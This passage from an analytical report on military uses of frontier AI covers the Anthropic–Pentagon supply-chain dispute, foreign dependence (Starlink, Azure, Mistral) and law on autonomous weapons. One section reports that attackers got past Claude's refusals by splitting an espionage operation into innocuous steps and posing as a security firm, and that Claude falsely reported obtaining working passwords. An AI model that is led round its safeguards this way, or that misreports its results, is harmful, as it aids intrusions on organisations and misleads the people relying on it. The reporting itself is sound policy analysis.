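| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Hostile motive required | Yes | No, according to the majority |
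| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking and sabotage. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and the government could not explain why a contract dispute would lead the company to sabotage its own software. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might supply a corrupted new version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

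Lin also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered milder measures.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that section 4713 did not require one. According to the National Law Review, the majority reasoned that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product and not why, and that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it in a way that prevented it from performing certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

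The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, so the Pentagon did not need strong evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists two incidents that the majority relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

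The California record makes both incidents look like weaker evidence. The refusals appear to have occurred at the CDC, which was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. In the case of the operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

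Judge Lin described the limits on Pentagon use as purely contractual, while the D.C. Circuit emphasised training. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a contract can forbid a use that the model would perform if asked. But neither incident shows that Claude Gov had been trained to refuse either disputed use.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. The ruling could presumably also cover Anthropic's rivals, because they train their models to refuse some requests.

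The wording of the statutes only partly explains why the two rulings differ. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Lin was also judging broader measures, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the contractor ban. After both rulings, her injunction still covered those broader measures, but the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own contracts under section 4713, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

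### Who should decide

Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If companies could exclude lawful uses of their models, the limits on American forces would depend partly on the executives of the leading laboratories, whom voters cannot remove as they can a president who misuses force.

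The government also argues that soldiers need dependable tools. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software keeps control over its lawful uses. Michael claims that Anthropic offered to grant exceptions to one of its limits if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. A commander under missile attack would have little time to wait for a company's lawyers to respond.

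Even rare refusals could matter. Suppose analysts asked a model ten questions about each of the 340 or so targets struck daily in Iran, and it wrongly refused one question in a thousand. They would get three or four refusals a day. Most would delay them by only a few minutes, but nobody could predict which would come at a critical moment.

Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). Their argument is a reason to worry about every frontier model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

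Anthropic's case for the limits starts from its knowledge of how Claude behaves in training and testing, including failures that a customer might discover only in combat. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Anthropic based the limits on this knowledge and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in operations. The Pentagon runs its own tests before it deploys a model, but it would need to run a very large number to find rare failures.

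The company also claims a right to refuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The president's authority over the armed forces does not obviously require a particular company to sell them a product for every purpose. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but objected to the penalties it added.

The government's argument from elected authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not to bar contractors from using it for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's argument from reliability applies better to weapons than to surveillance, since a model might be very good at sifting through Americans' data. Amodei's main objection to surveillance was that the law had fallen behind, and legislators normally decide whether to update a law. The reliability argument would also no longer hold if Anthropic's models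 became reliable enough.

### What the other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Those suppliers' terms are hard to check because most of the contracts are not public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contract records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

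OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon. They allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI later announced that it had added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's terms excluded lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's weapons clause mostly turns rules that already bind the Pentagon into contractual duties. Pentagon policy does not require a human to approve every attack, so the clause allows some autonomous weapons that Anthropic's terms would have ruled out.

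OpenAI and the Pentagon also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a direct competitor on the day it won the business Anthropic had lost, but his criticism is fair if the layer only enforces existing law. If it can also block lawful requests, OpenAI has kept some of the control that the Pentagon objected to in Anthropic's case.

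Google and xAI fall under the same January strategy, so any new AI contract they sign with the Pentagon should contain "any lawful use" language. Such a contract can still include a promise about human oversight, but the exact wording affects whether that promise is binding or only describes what the parties intend.

### Whether the limits changed military conduct

Anthropic's limits constrained the Pentagon only if it would have gone further without them, and there is little public evidence that it would have. The military reportedly used Claude in the Venezuela operation in January 2026, while both exclusions were in force. It used Claude again in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The most important known use of Claude in combat was helping human staff choose targets, which neither exclusion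 covered.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that operated without human involvement. If that is true, the limits forbade things the Pentagon did not plan to do, and the dispute was about who had the authority to forbid them. Excluding autonomous weapons probably had little immediate effect, since drones mostly run small dedicated models rather than models like Claude.

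The Pentagon's insistence on removing the limits is some evidence that it wanted the option of those uses later. It might also have quietly avoided a forbidden use before the dispute began. Anthropic would not have known, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

The Pentagon's choice of supplier did change. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

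Michael also described Anthropic's limits more broadly than the court record does, saying that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The California ruling found that only the two exclusions had remained in dispute. If he is right, the terms affected more of the Pentagon's ordinary work than the ruling suggests.

The decision rule from the first section shows why one company's refusal may have little effect. In that section's table, a system with 90 per cent reliability was worth +15. Suppose its supplier refuses, and the next best model is 89 per cent reliable and costs 5 more to install. The value falls to +5, so the state still deploys. If that model were only 87 per cent reliable, the value would be −5 and the refusal would stop deployment.

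A supplier's limit is most effective when its model is well ahead of the others, or when all the leading companies refuse the same use. In early 2026, at least three other American companies had models that the Pentagon considered usable, and one signed an agreement the day Anthropic was expelled.

Mythos may be an example of the first situation. News reports cited in the California ruling said that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, began using it in April, weeks after the government labelled Anthropic a security risk. Freedom Bunker quotes Michael as saying in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software weaknesses. The government seems to have been less willing to do without Anthropic when it had no equally good substitute.

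The penalties may affect which terms future suppliers accept. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It still went public in November at a valuation of well over $1 trillion, so a large company can survive such a dispute. A small company that depended on defence contracts probably could not, and might accept "any lawful use" without argument.

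### Use without permission

Some states use commercial models without any agreement with the supplier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

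The attackers got around Claude's refusals by dividing the operation into steps that looked harmless and by pretending to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation, which outsiders have had little means of checking.

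The trained refusals failed because an attacker and a company testing its own defences can make the same technical request, and Claude could not verify which it was dealing with. Anthropic noticed the activity because the group was using its commercial service, and it closed the accounts. It could not have done this with Claude Gov, whose users it cannot monitor. Anthropic therefore had more practical control over a hostile state's spies than over its own government. That control also depended on the spies using a model that runs on the company's servers, since no company can cut off a group that has downloaded an open-weight model.

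## Sovereignty and dependence on foreign systems

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could choose among several other American models. Most governments have no leading AI company at home, so losing a foreign supplier could leave them without a usable system. Officials call this a matter of sovereignty, but they use that word for three separate concerns.

Technological independence means a state does not rely on a model, chip or network that another state or a foreign company can withdraw. Freedom from outside scrutiny means it keeps its code, data and military doctrine away from foreign inspectors. Territorial sovereignty is its right to decide what other states do on its soil, so they need its consent or another legal ground to use force there. A state can have one of these without the others. If France ran only French models, it would still need a legal ground to send drones into another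 country.

### What a supplier can take back

The damage from a withdrawal depends on what the state bought.

| Purchase | Effect of a withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's servers | Stops at once |
| Satellite link | Stops at once, or only in certain areas or above a certain speed |
| Model installed on the state's own computers | Keeps working, without updates |
| Processors | Keep working, but the state cannot add or replace any |

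The decision rule from the first section can include this risk, again with invented numbers. Suppose a foreign system is worth +15 if it stays available and −85 if the supplier cuts it off in the middle of an operation, after units have come to rely on it. A domestic system that is 88 per cent reliable is worth +5, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it. Holding back from deployment is worth 0 to a state at peace and −30 to a state at war.

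| Chance of a cut-off | Value of foreign system | Choice with a home system available | Choice at peace, no home system | Choice at war, no home system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +10 | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| 12% | +3 | Home | Foreign | Foreign |
| 20% | −5 | Home | Hold back | Foreign |
| 40% | −25 | Home | Hold back | Foreign |

Dependence on a foreign AI system stops a state from deploying it militarily only if access is fairly likely to be cut off, the state has no substitute, and it can tolerate a delay. Otherwise, the state either accepts the risk or changes supplier.

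### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit had used the calls to prepare air strikes and identify targets in Gaza. Azure reportedly helped transcribe and translate the recordings, which the unit could then cross-reference with Israel's AI targeting systems. These tasks are narrower than those Claude performs in Maven.

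Microsoft does not open its customers' files in such investigations, so it searched its own business records. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff that September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the records supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The unit had apparently already moved the recordings out of a Dutch data centre within days of the article, and it planned to transfer them to Amazon, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

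The withdrawal therefore sent the work to Amazon and Google, two other American companies. Israel had prepared for this in 2021, when it chose them for a government cloud contract called Nimbus. Both promised data centres in Israel, which would keep government data away from foreign regulators. Globes reports that the agreements are believed to make it hard for the companies to cancel. Israel relied on these promises instead of building its own cloud, and it is unclear whether the companies could keep them if the US government ordered otherwise.

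Other defence ministries have reason to pay attention because in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its security customers worldwide (אדלסון, 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*).

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews steer drones over Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A unit at the front would need a similar link to use a frontier model in a distant data centre. Ukraine also uses Starshield, a military version that relies on the same satellites.

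Ukraine had an early warning about depending on a foreign system. Musk ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage over parts of the country during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, and surveillance drones lost their connection, according to a Reuters investigation described in Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). Reuters based its account of the order on three people familiar with it, and SpaceX disputed the report.

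Ukraine went on to use Starlink more. ot.gr's *Starlink* (2026) attributes this to the wide availability of terminals and a $500 subscription. In 2025 Dario Garcia de Viedma of the Elcano Institute, a Spanish think tank, said that sovereignty had become secondary to winning the war, according to tportal's *Postaje li Ukrajina previše ovisna o Musku?*.

Russia had also come to depend on Starlink, which it used without SpaceX's permission. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, and Russian units' communications got worse, the Warsaw institute OSW (2026) reported. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said Russia then rushed terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, according to Vesti.bg's *Русия търси алтернатива на Starlink за комуникациите на фронта* (2026). These terminals have dishes 60 to 120 centimetres across,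 which can be used in a trench but not on a small drone.

In mid-October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above 100 miles (160 kilometres) per hour. Beskrestnov said Ukraine had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The limit affected attack drones and some of the interceptors that protect cities from Russia's jet-powered drones. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars, ot.gr reports. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry said Starlink and Starshield were both working at more than 400 kilometres per hour. In November, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the limit had returned, according to UA.News' *US Space Force awards Eutelsat a contract worth over $60 million* (2026).

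Kyiv depended on both SpaceX and the US government, and it is still unclear who ordered the Starshield limit. A Reuters explainer, *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, cites both officials who blamed the White House and a Wall Street Journal report that blamed Musk. Musk said that the US government controls Starshield, and President Trump denied any part in the decision. Musk did admit to throttling the commercial Starlink service, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026).

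European substitutes are years away from matching Starlink. Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink* reports that OneWeb, run by the French company Eutelsat, has about 600 satellites, while Starlink has more than 11,000, and that customers have already booked all of OneWeb's capacity in Ukraine. The European Union plans to start launching its own constellation, IRIS², in 2029. The EU's existing government service cannot control drones, according to BBC reporting in Proto Thema's *Αγωνία στην Ουκρανία μετά την επίθεση Μασκ για το Starlink*. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is developing satellites.

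The October limit was a constraint because it stopped missions, but an American company or government imposed it on Ukraine. Kyiv never chose to hold back. It behaved like the state at war in the table above, which uses the foreign system even when a cut-off is quite likely.

### France and Mistral

In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry awarded Mistral, a French AI company, a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement covers models, AI assistants and document-processing tools. It is open to all the armed services and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it.

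Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies", Leo Marchandon reported for Reuters in January 2026. If France holds installed copies, Mistral could not switch them off remotely, just as Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov. France is more dependent on foreign suppliers for processors, since American companies design most of the leading ones.

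A framework agreement lets French forces use Mistral's models, but it does not show how much they use them, and the uses described so far are closer to staff work than to choosing targets. It is also unknown whether France would have moved faster with an American model. The agreement is good evidence that France steered its spending towards a domestic supplier, but it hardly suggests restraint, because it makes AI available to every service at once. If Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, France is accepting lower reliability in exchange for independence.

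Most European states have no domestic AI developer comparable to France's Mistral, and buying from Mistral would only change which foreign country they depended on. NATO's purchase of Maven in 2025 suggests that many of them still accept American systems. Canada, by contrast, has put CA$2.3 billion into a satellite network from the Canadian company Telesat, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026).

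Even the United States buys foreign satellite services. In November 2026, Eutelsat's American division announced a two-year contract to provide the US Space Force with OneWeb links, UA.News reports. The Space Force also has a contract with SpaceX, so it could lose OneWeb without much harm.

### Keeping code and data from outsiders

In September 2026 the parties to the CCW, the 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, were finishing a report on autonomous weapons. Türkiye's delegate said that nothing in it should be "read as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. She added that each state would review the legality of its weapons in line with its own obligations. Türkiye also opposed treating the work as a step towards a binding treaty. It was ready to join the consensus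 on the basis of these understandings.

Türkiye made the statement to guard against a future reading of the text, not to turn away an inspector. Its worry is reasonable, because an enemy who has a target detector's code can design decoys to fool it, and training images can reveal what a state's sensors can see. Arms companies, which Türkiye has built up over many years, also want to protect their designs from competitors.

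A government may promise that an officer approves every attack, but others have to take its word, because a weapon with manual and automatic modes looks the same from the outside in either mode. Arms control therefore faces the problem of whether inspectors could check such a promise without seeing the code.

A defence ministry that wants to keep its use of a system secret from the supplier will also tend to prefer suppliers that ask less about it. Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon and Google give the Israeli government more freedom to collect data.

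Secrecy can also delay deployment. A ministry that refuses to send classified data to a foreign company's servers has to wait until a supplier offers a model the ministry can install itself, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon and Mistral is doing for France.

### Crossing borders

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. A government can also consent to foreign forces on its territory. The law on cyber operations that fall short of force is less settled. France holds that breaking into computer systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such operations can violate, although it agrees that states may not coercively interfere in each other's affairs.

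These rules apply whatever software a state uses. They limit where and against whom it may use a system, but not whether it may own one. They do not restrict a state that wants AI targeting software to defend its own territory.

Cheap unmanned systems lower the political risk of sending aircraft across a border. A government that loses a drone instead of a crewed aircraft loses some money, but no pilot is killed or captured, and it can perhaps deny having sent the drone. Most of this effect comes from removing the crew, and the US relied on it for drone strikes abroad long before frontier models existed. AI adds to it by letting drones operate with fewer trained pilots and without a constant communications link. But the state whose border is crossed may be just as angry about a drone as about a jet, and its retaliation would restore much of the political risk.

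Territorial sovereignty has not prevented the use of frontier AI in operations abroad. The United States reportedly used Claude in the raid in Venezuela that captured Maduro, without his government's consent. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations.

Ukraine has a legal ground for striking inside Russia because it is defending itself, but its suppliers have set tighter limits than the law does. Starshield does not work over Russian territory, so Ukraine attacks oil refineries there with drones that do not depend on it. According to The Insider, Zelenskyy also said that the Trump administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless those strikes ended.

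### Does sovereignty restrain deployment?

The argument that dependence on foreigners makes states hold back has four premises:

1. Military AI relies on models, chips or networks that foreigners can withdraw.
2. Governments weigh that risk before they deploy.
3. They cannot get an adequate substitute in time.
4. They would rather go without than depend on the foreign system.

SpaceX and Microsoft have shown that suppliers do withdraw services. Governments also weigh this risk, although the French contract is better evidence of that than Ukraine's behaviour before October 2026. The argument is weaker on substitutes. Israel found substitutes immediately, and France had a domestic one. Ukraine had nothing as good as Starlink but was unwilling to give it up. None of the three states held back a working system because it was foreign.

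The argument is more likely to hold for a small state at peace, which has no AI company and can wait. If its defence ministry quietly decided against an American model, the decision might leave no public trace. The argument could therefore be right about some states that nobody has studied.

Some argue that concern for sovereignty mostly speeds up national programmes. Fear of a cut-off gives governments a reason to pay for their own models, satellites and guidance systems, and each new supplier makes a foreign refusal matter less. There is good evidence that governments spend money for this reason, but weaker evidence that the spending will lead to faster deployment. The EU's IRIS² satellites will not begin launching until 2029, and money spent on copying a foreign system could have been spent on something else. A domestic supplier can also refuse, as the Pentagon's litigation with Anthropic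 shows.

The same critics say that sovereignty blocks common rules, and they cite evidence about scrutiny. Türkiye's statement supports a milder version of this claim. Türkiye accepted the text, but on terms that would prevent other states from demanding the code or data they might need to check compliance. One statement cannot show how many governments would insist on the same terms.

Territorial sovereignty provides the best case for restraint, but a narrow one. A government that cares whether it has legal grounds for an attack abroad will use its AI in fewer places if it lacks them. It can still deploy the same system at home, and cheaper drones make cross-border attacks more tempting.

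## Existing law and national rules on human control

A state with legal grounds to use force must still use it lawfully, both at home and abroad. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has no special rule on AI. It regulates attacks whatever equipment the attacker uses, and places duties on states, commanders and soldiers. Some governments have added their own rules. The best-known one, the Pentagon's, does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people read it that way.

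### What the law requires of an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, and an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the rule of precaution, an attacker must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

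These rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The core of the rules still binds all three as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as legally binding.

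Distinction is easiest for an autonomous weapon when the targets are objects such as tanks and warships, which are always military by nature. Other objects become targets only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to carrying civilians. A drone could not detect from the bus's shape that it was no longer a target. Distinction is harder still with people, because the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations.

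Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. A commander can make that judgement before launching an autonomous weapon, but the situation can change more the longer the weapon searches, so the weapon must stay within an area and a period for which the judgement holds.

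### How a lawyer reviews a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. States disagree about whether customary law requires the same of states that are not party to the protocol. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a regular review procedure, and the treaty does not require them to publish the results.

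Consider an invented drone that searches an area by itself and attacks the first tank it recognises. A lawyer could review it in five steps:

1. Describe the weapon and its normal use, including the software version, the types of target, the search area and the flight time.
2. Look for a treaty that bans this kind of weapon, as one protocol bans blinding lasers. No treaty bans a drone that hunts tanks.
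3. Apply the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody can aim at a specific military objective.
4. Compare the test results with the places where the forces expect to use it.
5. Approve it, reject it or approve it with limits on where and how to use it.

AI causes most of the trouble at the fourth step. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it examines n civilian vehicles before it reaches a real tank, and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.995^n. Engineers then retrain the software to find camouflaged tanks. It now detects 95 per cent of tanks instead of 90, but mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks instead of 0.5.

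| Civilian vehicles examined first | Chance of attacking one, old software | Chance of attacking one, new software |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (desert) | 1% | 4% |
| 60 (farmland) | 26% | 70% |

Even if an engineer considered the update an improvement, a lawyer who had approved the drone for use in the desert would have to review it again. Neither version seems fit for use over farmland. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the lawyer would also have to consider what the forces would use instead, such as unguided artillery, which could do more harm.

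If the software keeps learning after the forces receive it, it soon differs from the version the lawyer approved. Unpredictable behaviour is a separate problem, and ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper, warns about non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. Most language models work this way because they choose words partly by chance. Chance alone does not make a weapon unlawful, since artillery shells scatter too. But gunners know how widely their shells scatter, whereas nobody can measure in advance how a model will behave in conditions unlike those of its training and tests.

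Frontier models also have no single normal use. A reviewer can list the targets of a tank-hunting drone, but an analyst can ask a language model almost anything. The model's maker may replace it within months. A review of targeting software built on such a model would have to specify the version and the permitted tasks, or it would soon be out of date.

The Pentagon has meanwhile been trying to speed up legal reviews of weapons. A 2026 memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones calls for reviews generally within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official announcement. The final wording may differ, because Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a reissue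 of such guidance in November. Ten days could be enough to review a weapon aimed at uncrewed aircraft, particularly as testing time does not count, but it would be a short time to examine software that looks for people.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person has to assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but that the directive does not require manual control or a human in the loop. After that decision, the weapon can operate by itself.

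The directive contains a procedure for approving lethal autonomous weapons, so US policy does not ban them. A US colonel misread the policy in 2021, and a defence official still misread it in 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. They check, among other things, that it will finish its attack within the intended time and area and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator for further input. They also need a legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including some against an enemy who adapts.

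Many weapons do not need their approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, not people
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

An operator can select an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a specific group. The hypothetical drone above would therefore need senior approval, while a missile sent against one known column of tanks would not. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

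Updates can trigger a new senior review if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements can conflict, because a quick correction might itself be a substantial change, and the directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially".

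It is hard to tell how much the directive has restricted autonomous weapons. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through senior review. A developer might also redesign a drone as semi-autonomous to avoid the review, and outsiders would not notice this effect. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the risks, and experts told the trade publication Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

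### What changed in Washington in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. President Trump blamed earlier administrations' bureaucracy for slowing the adoption of AI, but his memorandum still requires testing and controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a weapon with a human on the loop would meet.

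In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security, an online law journal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego had already asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when AI recommends the targets. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to make an ally withdraw permission for US bases or overflights. If Pentagon officials share that fear, they have a selfish reason to test thoroughly.

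The Pentagon had also revised its procedures for choosing targets in April. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it. The chapter raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. The revised document warns against relying too heavily on AI results without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg article. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts can both be true because the chapter describes future systems.

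Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. None of these provisions requires a person to approve each conventional attack.

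A 2023 bill would have barred AI from launching nuclear weapons, but Congress never passed it. The defence authorisation bills for 2027 had also not become law by mid-November 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July and that the Senate had not taken up its own. The Senate version would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, which would probably speed up their adoption. Both versions expire if Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027. The committees would then start again under Democratic control, because Democrats won both chambers in November.

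A president can cancel a policy much more easily than a statute. The June memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy in the 2025 act remains until Congress changes it.

### Britain and China

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
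|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by Article 36 | No, but reviews weapons as its own policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public position | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Opposes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons |
| Published approval procedure | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Defence ministry rules on AI risk, plus legal review | None comparable |

The British government has said it does not possess fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. What this rules out depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous". British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition, but the government declined. In 2024 the defence ministry issued a directive on dependable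 AI that made named senior officers responsible for AI risks in their parts of the organisation. Like its American counterpart, the directive regulates how Britain approves systems more than which ones it may have.

In 2022, China submitted a definition to the United Nations talks under which a weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must meet all five criteria, so a Chinese drone with an off switch could select and attack people by itself and still fall outside the definition. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop. China may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders cannot check whether its forces follow them.

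### When software recommends and an officer decides

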